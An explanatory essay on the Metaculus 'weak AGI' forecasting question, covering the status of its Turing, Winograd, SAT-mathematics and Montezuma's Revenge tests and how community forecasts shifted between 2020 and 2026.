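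The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered about tasks reached 50% in 2047, while the combined forecast of the 774 who answered about occupations reached 50% in 2116. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, or at least close to that date. Earlier surveys had found the same pattern. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, which reports the 2016 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour only after 122 years, far later than for all tasks.

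Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. Before the question about all occupations, people also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

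That last difference fits the arithmetic. A combined milestone is reached only when its slowest part is, and naming one of the last occupations draws attention to that part. People who read "every task" may instead have pictured a fairly typical task. This is only a conjecture, since the survey didn't vary the preliminary questions separately from the wording.

The survey also appears to breach the upper limit. Its participants put the 50% date for solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, 27 years away, in 2050, which is three years after the date for every task. One could reply that machines might outdo people at every task without solving such problems, because no human worker can reliably solve them. Different people also answered the two questions. Still, the date for "every task" leaves very little time for the slowest tasks.

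A composite question names its tests, as the occupations question named some jobs, and this may help forecasters notice the slowest one. But the survey's own milestones covered the whole economy, so it can't show how large the effect would be for four tests with exact pass marks. It also doesn't show which of the two dates was more accurate. Wording matters even without a list. People asked for the probability by fixed years put machines that can do every task 34 years away, while people asked for the year at fixed probabilities put them 17 years away.

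The tournament's participants were no more consistent in a survey after it ended, despite having spent months on forecasting. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which the organisers defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous yearly record. When asked directly whether output would rise that much by 2100, the median superforecaster gave a lower chance, 3%, despite the extra 30 years.

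## 2019 to 2025: what became of each of the four tests

When the January 2020 question opened, the last Loebner Prize contest had already taken place, and a language model had just passed the original Winograd test. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the exam's pass mark in 2023, though not in the form that the question requires. By the end of 2025, apparently no one had published a result for a general system on Montezuma's Revenge within the 100-hour limit.

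### The end of the Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner died in 2016, and his prize had lost its funding by 2019, according to the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*. That year the contest moved to Swansea University and became part of a public exhibition. It had no judges, so nobody could win the silver medal, which required fooling them.

Seventeen programs took part in the 2019 Loebner Prize and Mitsuku won again, as Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reported. The organisers had planned to continue the contest, and in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) one of them described the new format as a regular part of an annual exhibition. But there was no contest in 2020 or afterwards.

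Two years later, on 24 September 2021, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened and drew five forecasters. Their median was July 2031. They gave about a 10% probability to a silver medal before 20 October 2021, although there was no contest at which anyone could have won one. On 27 October Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because the prize no longer existed.

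The January 2020 question did not have this problem because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, whereas the 2021 question required the organisers to award the medal.

Deciding which tests are of that type isn't easy, even when a question covers only those tests. The 2020 clause links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which drew 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. In December 2024 that question was closed to new forecasts but had not yet been resolved.

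### What "Loebner silver" came to mean

Metaculus administrators read the clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, not novices, because transcripts of past contests contained Winograd questions.

The reasoning is plausible, since a person who asks a chatbot what "they" refers to probably knows where chatbots tend to fail. It is weaker if the questions came from the qualifying round, because the organisers wrote those and put the same 20 to every program. The administrators' explanation doesn't distinguish between the two rounds. Many qualifying questions needed no expertise. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) shows that one of the first questions in that year's qualifying round was whether the program consented to a recording of the conversation. The chatbot Aidan answered "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

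On this reading, the Turing test overlaps with the Winograd test. If informed judges are likely to ask Winograd questions, a system that can't answer them will probably fail both tests. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of passing each test as if they were independent counts the same weakness twice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that systems will still be bad at Winograd questions in a given year, and that judges would always exploit this. The Turing test forecast should already include that 20%, and a system that passes the Turing test is almost certain to pass the Winograd test. The overlap mattered more in 2020 than it does now, because language models now answer most Winograd questions correctly.

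The administrators didn't settle how long the conversations should last or how many judges to use. The natural default is the old contest's rules, including its 25-minute rounds.

### Turing tests with language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment, whose first results came out in March 2025. Each participant had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and people who take part in online studies for pay.

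A perfect imitation should win 50% of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73% with a "persona" prompt, an instruction to play a particular human character with a particular writing style, and 36% without it. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the judges could usually, but not always, spot a bad machine.

The researchers then ran a replication with 15-minute conversations. The newer model GPT-5 won 59.3% of these, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. That still passes the 50% standard, but because both the model and the length changed, it is hard to say how much the extra ten minutes helped the judges.

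Two other teams got very different results. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions exactly and set no time limit. After the team excluded faulty trials, 37 games remained, and the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of them.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave one model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy version, a participant chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder version, a judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, and both the judge and the human partner earned a bonus if the judge was right. When the model had a persona prompt, 18 of 41 people recognised it in the easy version and 22 of 31 in the harder one. A system can therefore pass or fail depending on the test's design, although these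 two versions differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

| Experiment | Length | System | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 | 59% |
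| Rahimov and colleagues, harder version | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 29% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | GPT-4-Turbo with persona | 3% |

The low figures at the bottom are weak evidence about the best models. Llama 3.2 1B is hundreds of times smaller than the other Llama in the table, and with 31 judges the true detection rate could be from about 53% to 84%. Temtsin and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4, and told it to write in "formal language", which is unusual for a student in a chat.

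Critics have also challenged the high figures. Rahimov and colleagues object that the participants in Jones and Bergen's study earned nothing extra for a correct answer, played both judge and human partner, and exchanged a median of only about eight messages. They also find it suspicious that almost a quarter of the judges mistook ELIZA for a person. These are good reasons to doubt that the judges tried as hard as they could, but not to think that the machines did badly, since GPT-4.5 and ELIZA faced the same kind of judge and GPT-4.5 won three times as often.

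None of these experiments meets Metaculus's criteria as the administrators interpret them. The judges in Jones and Bergen's study were not chosen for their knowledge of AI, and even the longer games were ten minutes shorter than the Loebner format. Temtsin and colleagues ran the test most faithful to Turing and gave their judges plenty of time, but they deliberately excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines.

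A failure in front of novices is more informative here than a pass. If students with no special knowledge can identify GPT-4-Turbo 36 times out of 37, informed judges can presumably do so too. But GPT-4.5's success with novices doesn't show that it would fool someone who knows what to ask. The San Diego results offer slight evidence that such knowledge helps. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this may be because they could ask each other about the campus. Up to the end of 2025, nobody seems to have published a 25-minute test of a leading model with well-informed judges, though it would cost very little compared with training the model.

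### How language models passed the Winograd test

The first round of the 2016 competition used ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from books. Cohn explains in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that no program did well enough to reach the second round, so the competition never got to real Winograd questions. The best score of 58% comes from the first round.

The first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5%, and that November another team reached 90.1%.

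These later systems were language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to estimate how likely a word is in a given place. To answer the question about the councilmen, a program can replace "they" with "the councilmen", then with "the demonstrators", and choose the version that has the higher probability under the model, so nobody has to write down facts about councils or violence. The researchers improved the results with fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, in this case other pronoun problems.

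In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed at its main purpose because it wasn't an adequate test of common sense. Their conclusion carries some weight because two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create the test.

They give several reasons. Word associations gave away the answers to some questions, a flaw Levesque had warned about. An earlier study had found 37 such questions among the 273. Another group had shown that scores fell significantly after stricter marking and corrections for hints in the data and leaks from the training text. The test also covered only a little of what people know. For example, it contained hardly anything about crafts, farming, or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

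In their view, the deeper mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way a person does. People seem to use common sense to work out what "they" refers to, so the designers thought that any program that succeeded would have common sense too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that he expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making any progress on understanding.

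Part of this argument is now dated. It rests mainly on systems specially trained on pronoun problems, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the study of leaks and hints didn't cover models without such training. GPT-4 later did nearly as well with five worked examples and no fine-tuning. It could also write programs and pass law exams, so it is hard to attribute its score to a trick for one kind of sentence. But the criticism of the test still holds, because a high score alone couldn't have shown which kind of system had earned it.

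### WinoGrande and the missing scores

WinoGrande, the 2020 question's example of a "robust" version, was meant to avoid some of these problems. Paid online workers wrote its sentences, and software then removed those that were easy to answer by association. People score about 94% on it. When it was released in 2019, the best model scored 79%.

Kocijan and colleagues write that WinoGrande's questions are often flawed and fall far short of the original guidelines. Davis produced only about three good questions an hour, and a collection of 44,000 can't have had that kind of attention. The 2020 question names WinoGrande, so a score on it presumably still counts, but flawed questions may lower a model's score by a few points.

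Those few points matter because the pass mark is 90%. These are some of the published scores:

| Model | Date | WinoGrande score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MoE-32B (Google) | February 2022 | 96.1% | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande's training questions |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 87.5% | Five worked examples |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 88.5% | Five worked examples |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 78.8% | Five worked examples |

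A specialised model had passed the mark by 2022, while the best general models fell just short of it. Companies also stopped reporting WinoGrande scores for their models at about that time. Neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024 nor Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June included the test in its table of results. WinoGrande no longer distinguished the best models from one another, and companies preferred harder tests.

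Developers of models with downloadable weights kept using WinoGrande to test those models before training them to follow instructions, which is why Gemma 3 has a score from 2025. But Gemma 3 is a small model, much less capable than the best models of its time. The leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026 apparently have no published WinoGrande score.

Hardly anyone doubts that a model that can solve new olympiad problems could get 90% on WinoGrande, unless faulty questions prevent it. But a strict administrator who looked for a general system with a published score of 90% would find two near misses from before mid-2024 and almost nothing after that. The missing score could still be obtained, since the questions are public and anyone with access to a model could run them in an afternoon. Davis also wrote 60 Winograd questions in 2015 that were still unpublished in 2022. They would be a better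 check on memorisation, though each mistake would lower the score by 1.7 percentage points.

### The mathematics exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, higher than about 89% of students. The pass mark in the 2020 question is about 600. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 590.

However, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the text of each question rather than images of the pages, and added a picture only where the question contained one. A version of GPT-4 that couldn't see pictures received a placeholder instead and still scored 690. The diagrams therefore made a difference of about one question, and the model could have met the pass mark without them.

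The ability to read the exam page remained unproved. The exam had 58 questions and a 600-point range, or roughly 10 points per question, so GPT-4 would have had to misread about ten questions it could otherwise solve before its score dropped to 600. Early vision models did make such mistakes, especially with graphs. Later models routinely read whole documents, and by 2025 little doubt remained, but the lack of formal proof was still enough to hold up a question that requires a single system to pass every test.

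The question also requires a standard exam from about 2015 to 2020, while OpenAI took its exams from either recent official papers or practice books for 2022 and 2023. To get a result that clearly fits the question, someone would have to photograph an old paper and run the test again.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, replaced the paper exam with a digital one outside the United States in March 2023 and inside it in March 2024. The new mathematics section has two parts of 22 questions each. The exam is adaptive, so a student who does well in the first part gets a harder second part. Two students with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different scores.

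The 2020 question specifies SAT papers from a range of years. Those papers still exist, and so do the tables that convert correct answers into scores and percentiles. The pass mark can't change over time, because the question compares a system with students from the same year as the paper. If the question had referred to "the current SAT", testing a model properly would now require the College Board's software, or a good copy of it.

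The exam papers in the fixed set have all been online for years, along with worked solutions, so a model may have memorised the answers. To check GPT-4's training data for exam questions, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for exact matches. It then recalculated the score without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

A search for exact strings finds copied questions but misses reworded ones and forum discussions of the solutions. Testing models on new questions is a better check. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some weaker models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models did about as well on both. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and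 Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. After that, it was hard to believe that leading models needed to remember old papers to pass a school exam.

Training on old papers therefore makes this test less informative about weak models than about strong ones.

### Montezuma's Revenge before the question opened

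OpenAI had already described a program in October 2018 that occasionally explored all 24 rooms. Besides the game's own points, the program received a bonus for reaching screens that looked unfamiliar, so going through a door could earn a reward even when there was nothing to collect on the other side. But a standard training run lasted about 2 billion frames, which at the game's 60 frames a second is more than 9,000 hours of play, compared with the question's limit of 100 hours.

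A month later, researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore, a very different program. The researchers thought earlier programs had failed partly because they lost track of promising places. A program might find a new corridor, die, and then spend its next thousand attempts somewhere else.

Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached. It works in these steps:

1. Shrink the screen to a tiny, coarse picture, and treat all screens that give the same picture as one place.
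2. Choose a place from the list, with a preference for those it has visited less.
3. Return to that place by loading a saved state of the game.
4. Play at random from there, and add any new places to the list, along with the route to them.

Saved states greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the earlier example, a program that was right one time in four needed about 17 million attempts to make 12 correct choices in a row. If it can save its position after every third correct choice, each stage takes an average of 4³ = 64 attempts, and all four stages take 256.

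This search produces a list of routes, but a fixed route can fail if the timing changes slightly, for example if a skull rolls past a moment early. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, in which a neural network is trained on the best routes under slightly varying conditions until it can handle such changes. The network scored about 43,000 points on average. With some extra information, such as the explorer's position and the number of keys, it averaged more than 650,000, and its best game reached almost 18 million. DeepMind's standard human benchmark for the game is 4,753 points, and the human record at the time was about 1.2 million.

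None of this satisfies the 2020 question. Loading a saved state isn't one of the game's "standard controls", because a person at an Atari console can't do it. In a version published in 2021, the network learns to walk back to a place by itself. This meets the requirement for standard controls, but the program still needed billions of frames.

### Agent57 and the 100-hour limit

DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020, two months after the question opened. It was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. It scored about 9,350 points on Montezuma's Revenge without loading saved states.

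Agent57 receives two bonuses for novelty. One rewards screens unlike those it has seen in the current game, and fades as it revisits the same rooms. The other rewards screens unlike any it has seen in all its training. It also learns a range of playing styles, from one driven mostly by novelty to one driven only by points, and a separate part of the program tracks which style has been scoring well. This helps because Montezuma's Revenge requires much longer exploration than a simple shooting game, where it is better to start scoring at once.

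Training took almost 80 billion frames for the hardest games, equivalent to about 42 years of continuous play. In 2022 DeepMind cut this 200-fold to 390 million frames with an improved program. That is still about 1,800 hours of play, 18 times what the question allowed.

Some researchers study how to learn Atari games from very little play. Their usual benchmark allows about two hours per game and contains 26 games, but not Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers who cared most about this game used more practice than the question allows, and those who limited practice mostly worked on other games. Requiring both this game and limited practice makes the test hard, and also makes it unlikely that anyone will happen to publish the result.

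Even a program that learned Montezuma's Revenge in 99 hours would have met only one of the four conditions. Agent57 uses the same learning method for every game but trains a new network for each one, so the network that plays Montezuma's Revenge can't play Pong, let alone chat with a judge or take an exam.

Forecasters expected AI to meet the time limit eventually. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of only 30 minutes. In November 2025 the question was still open, with an estimate of April 2026 from 62 forecasters.

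### The condition of each test at the end of 2025

| Test | Condition | Best published result | Missing for the 2020 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Contest retired after 2019; people can still stage equivalent tests | GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games | A long test with well-informed judges |
| Winograd test | Original set passed in 2019 and then saturated; WinoGrande mostly unreported for leading models since mid-2024 | 96.1% for a specialised model, 88.5% for a general one | A general system with a published score of at least 90% on a robust version |
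| SAT mathematics | Pass mark reached in 2023; exam changed in 2023 and 2024 | 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 | A run on a 2015–2020 paper from page images alone |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Game unchanged; specialised agents explored all the rooms with too much practice; unreported for general systems | Average of more than 650,000 points for Go-Explore | A general system that explores all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play |

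## 2020 to 2026: how the forecasts moved and whether the last test has been passed

The median date for question 3479 has moved by decades since 2020. Many early values survive only because people copied them down at the time. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, gave the figure for 12 April 2022, and readers added older ones in the comments. Scott Alexander discussed it six days later in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) contains a log from April to December 2022, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives values for 2020 and 2023. Most later figures come from stored copies of Metaculus pages.

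| Date of forecast | Median | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 20 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong (comments) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong (comments) |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 354 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | New Savanna |
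| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 747 | The Decoder |
| About late 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 1,523 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
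| February 2026 | February 2028 | | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |

The forecasts are less precise than their exact dates suggest. On the afternoon of 19 April 2022, for example, the median moved from November to June 2032 in less than three hours.

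### The fall of 2022

In early April 2022 the median was still in the 2040s, and within about a week it fell to 2033. Alexander listed three developments from around then: DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a model whose paper suggested that companies could get better results from the same computing power. But Alexander doubted that these were bigger advances than several others of the previous decade, so it seemed odd that they should halve the forecast time remaining.

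Alternatively, the forecasters may have been influencing one another. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people change their minds because their friends have, without any new evidence.

Commenters on Leong's post suggested that the crowd had changed. The number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and the newcomers may have been people who were already worried about AI. If all 70 newcomers chose earlier dates than everyone else, the median of the 354 would be the 107th-earliest date among the original 284, or about their 38th percentile. That could be years earlier than the old median, because the forecasts varied so widely. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers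 could have moved the median further.

They probably don't explain the whole fall, because Metaculus's best forecasters also chose much earlier dates. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), people predicted when the top forecasters would expect AGI, as of that day. When the question closed in late April 2022, its 81 participants expected the answer to be May 2035. It turned out to be June 2030, only about 15 months later than the general crowd's median at the time, March 2029.

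Between 21 April and 19 June the median fell by another three years. In May DeepMind had announced Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. One forecaster explained that they had expected the question to resolve long after it became possible, because they doubted anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. After Gato did so, they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026.

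ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by 9 December the median had hardly moved. In 2023, around the time GPT-4 was released, it fell to January 2026.

### Why the date moved later again

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median moved from February 2027 to June 2028, even though AI improved quickly. Much of this shift comes from the passing of time. If a forecaster thinks the question has the same chance of resolving in every future month, their median date stays the same distance ahead as time passes. The community's median was 21 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in June 2026.

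The July 2025 forecast also shows how far the date should have moved if forecasters had learned only that nothing had happened. Let F(d) be the probability that the question resolves by date d. If it is still open at time t, the forecaster discards the probability that lay before t and rescales the rest, so the new median is the date m at which

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

In July 2025 the community gave a 25% probability to a date before 28 December 2025 and 50% to one before 2 May 2027. If the probability was spread fairly evenly between those dates, about 34% of the total was on dates that had passed by 20 June 2026. Excluding those dates moves the July forecast's median to the date by which it had originally reached 67%, which is roughly the beginning of 2029, since it reached 75% in May 2030. The actual median in June 2026 was about half a year earlier, so forecasters seem, if anything, to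 expect the milestone slightly sooner than they did in July 2025. The estimate is rough, partly because some people never update their forecasts, and their old probabilities can keep the published median too early.

A change in who was forecasting is a weak explanation for the shift in this period. Metaculus counted 1,663 forecasters in July 2025 and about 1,700 the following June, so fewer than 90 people joined. Even if they had all chosen later dates than everyone else, the median would have moved only to about the 53rd percentile of the existing group's forecasts. A few active users could have had more influence by updating often.

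Forecasters also do not appear to have lost confidence in AI generally. The median for the harder question, 5121, moved slightly earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to February 2033 in June 2026, while the median for the easier question moved eight months later. Forecasters on a related question also shortened the time they expected between weak AGI and superintelligence, from 42 months in about late 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 28 in the second half of 2026. Some of this shortening would happen anyway if they expected the weak AGI question to resolve later.

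Forecasters had generally underestimated what AI could do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most, and AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Yet the Metaculus question did not resolve by January 2026, the median date forecast in 2023. Missing one median date is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, since half of the probability lies after it, but progress in AI evidently doesn't guarantee progress on this question.

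In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's separate question about learning the Atari game in under 30 minutes was 28 February 2026, almost 14 months before the composite's median. If the two forecasts were consistent, forecasters didn't expect the game to be the last obstacle, although many people think it is. But only 61 people had answered the question about the game, and a specialised program may be enough to resolve it, while the composite requires a system that can also take an exam and talk to a judge.

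That leaves doubts about whether anyone would run the tests and whether Metaculus would accept the results. Both appear in the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. One trader bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Another thought that nobody would remove SAT problems from the training data just to satisfy Metaculus. A third asked what would happen if nobody staged the Loebner test but experts disagreed about whether a model would pass. The market's creator planned to go by expert opinion and basically expected weak AGI by the deadline, but bet on No because the experts might not recognise it.

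Such doubts can delay a forecast considerably. Someone might be 90% sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027, but think that, if it does, there is only a 50% chance that anyone will demonstrate it and get it accepted by then. Their forecast for the question is then 45%, which puts their median date after 2027. The published figures don't show how many forecasters think this way, but this reasoning, together with the passing of time, seems the best explanation of the later dates.

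### Four tests or general intelligence

In the comments on Leong's 2022 post, Ryan Carey warned that the question was about one system doing four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that this wouldn't be enough to automate all human work. Leong had acknowledged in a footnote that the criteria weren't quite what people usually mean by AGI, but thought the implications of meeting them would still be immense. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (2023) wondered whether the latest dates were a "fire alarm" for AGI.

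The same misunderstanding came up around a question session with Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One participant cited the Metaculus date as a forecast of fully general AI. Another pointed out that the question's definition was much weaker than Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI", which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The first admitted to having read the question too quickly. The second replied that this was mostly not the reader's fault, and that Metaculus and the forecasting community should write headlines that match the questions' conditions.

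Forecasters may make the mistake too. In a later forum discussion, a critic called the median forecasts for both questions unreasonably early, because people can recognize chatbots by their refusals and the chatbots' training data contain too many SAT exams. Another participant replied that people might be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the written conditions. The critic thought this was worse, since people on a forecasting site ought to read the conditions.

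There is some evidence that they were at least thinking about the headline. Metaculus lets users suggest and vote on "key factors" that might change a forecast. In October 2025 the page for Anthony's question displayed five, and none mentioned any of the four tests. The most popular, with 27 votes, was a Chinese war over Taiwan. The second, with 22, was a joke about an AI studying at an art school in Vienna. The others concerned the reliability of AI agents, limits on power and chips, and contracts for computing capacity. But voting is a casual feature of the site, and people may read the conditions carefully without voting.

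Between October 2025 and June 2026, however, only the easier question's median moved later. If most people had simply been answering "When will we have AGI?", both medians should have moved in the same direction. The difference suggests that enough people were paying attention to the easier question's particular conditions to affect its median.

Some people think that even the harder question falls short of general intelligence. After question 5121 resolves, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve as No if its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and as Yes if that seems absurd. The creator's rough standard is whether anything fundamental would prevent the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. The market stood at 76%, but it had very few traders and the outcome depends largely on the creator's judgement.

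The medians of both composite questions are therefore poor estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work. They could even be too late, if AI can do the work years before anyone runs a suitable Turing test.

### Claims that only the game remained

In January 2025 the blogger koratkar (2025) argued that the question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that only Montezuma's Revenge was left, with the other three tests "long since saturated". The post gave the length of the Turing test as two hours, but that condition comes from question 5121. The 2020 clause refers to the Loebner contest, and nobody had published a test of a leading model under the contest's conditions.

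koratkar tried out Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, on a simple homemade platform game. Operator found its own way to use a grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was slowly moving up. koratkar told it to keep pressing the button until a message announced the top level, and it then finished the game. The essay concludes that Operator met the original intention of the Atari condition. The finished version, whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, adds that it struggled with the exact challenge.

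The experiment suggests that planning was no longer the main difficulty. But it is weak evidence about the clause, which requires a system to play from the screen image, because koratkar had designed the game around Operator's poor vision. The hint about the ladder also helped with the part that Operator couldn't see.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a similar list on 14 February 2026. According to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test and GPT-4 had reached the required exam score, leaving only the Atari game.

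Mollick's list is a fair summary of how far AI had come, but it credits three different models, and the question requires one system to pass every test. GPT-4.5's best-known success was in short conversations with novices. GPT-3's success must have been on a version of the Winograd test other than WinoGrande, because even GPT-4 fell just short of the pass mark on WinoGrande. The list is therefore about whether AI has the abilities, and forecasters who expected the question to stay open for two more years could have agreed with most of it.

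### GPT-6 Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a run in which OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the third level of Montezuma's Revenge. The game paused while the model computed its moves. Krug doubted that the run met the detailed conditions of the Metaculus question.

The result was still important for the question because GPT-6 Astra is a general model that can also discuss its moves, solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation. Earlier programs that did well on the game, such as Go-Explore and Agent57, couldn't chat with a judge or take an exam. GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the "unified" system in the question than a chatbot connected to a separate game-playing program would be.

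The requirement to explore all 24 rooms is harder to judge. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*, an article on OpenAI's 2018 program, reports that these rooms make up the first level. A player can finish the level without entering all of them. Reaching the third level shows great skill but doesn't prove that the model entered every room, so somebody would have to count the rooms in the recording. If a few were missing, the model could presumably visit them in another run with different instructions.

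The clause also allows "just visual inputs and standard controls", so whether a run qualifies depends on the harness. That month, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through the puzzle game Portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The harness gave the model screenshots, but also information about the character's position. Providing that information in Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule.

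The pauses are less clearly a violation. A person at the console can't stop a rolling skull for a minute to plan a jump, so one could argue that pausing isn't a standard control. But in ordinary Atari research the game also waits for the program to choose each move, and nobody treats that as cheating. GPT-6 Astra takes much longer to choose. The question doesn't mention thinking time, and it was probably not meant to exclude the usual research method.

 

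Pauses make the 100-hour limit ambiguous. CozyBlaze's Portal run took about 24 hours, of which roughly two were play. At that ratio, 100 hours by the clock would include about eight hours of play, and 100 hours of play would take about 50 days. The phrase "real-time play" suggests that only time in the game counts, so thinking during pauses would not count toward the limit.

It is harder to tell what the model learned, and when. The clause requires a system to be "able to learn" the game, which for Agent57 meant practising until its network improved. A language model's network normally stays the same while it plays. The model can keep notes on how it died in earlier attempts, but it may also know the map from guides it read in training. The question doesn't forbid guides, and a system that needs no practice surely meets the purpose of a limit on practice. But the run would fail the condition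 if OpenAI had trained the model on Montezuma's Revenge itself for more than 100 hours, which only OpenAI could rule out.

| Condition | How the September 2026 run compares |
|---|---|
| One unified system | Very probably met, since a general model chose the moves |
| All 24 rooms | Not established by reaching level 3 |
| Visual input only | Depends on what the harness supplied |
| Standard controls | Probably met if pauses are acceptable |
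| Less than 100 hours of play | Probably met for the run itself; practice during training is unknown |

Even a perfect run would settle only one of the four tests, and someone would still have to run the other three on the same system. The Winograd test and the old SAT paper would probably take an afternoon, but the Turing test needs informed judges, human partners and a version of the model that will pose as a person. OpenAI could also try to settle all four with a "confident credible statement" that GPT-6 Astra can meet the conditions, but it doesn't appear to have made one.

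### The question's present status

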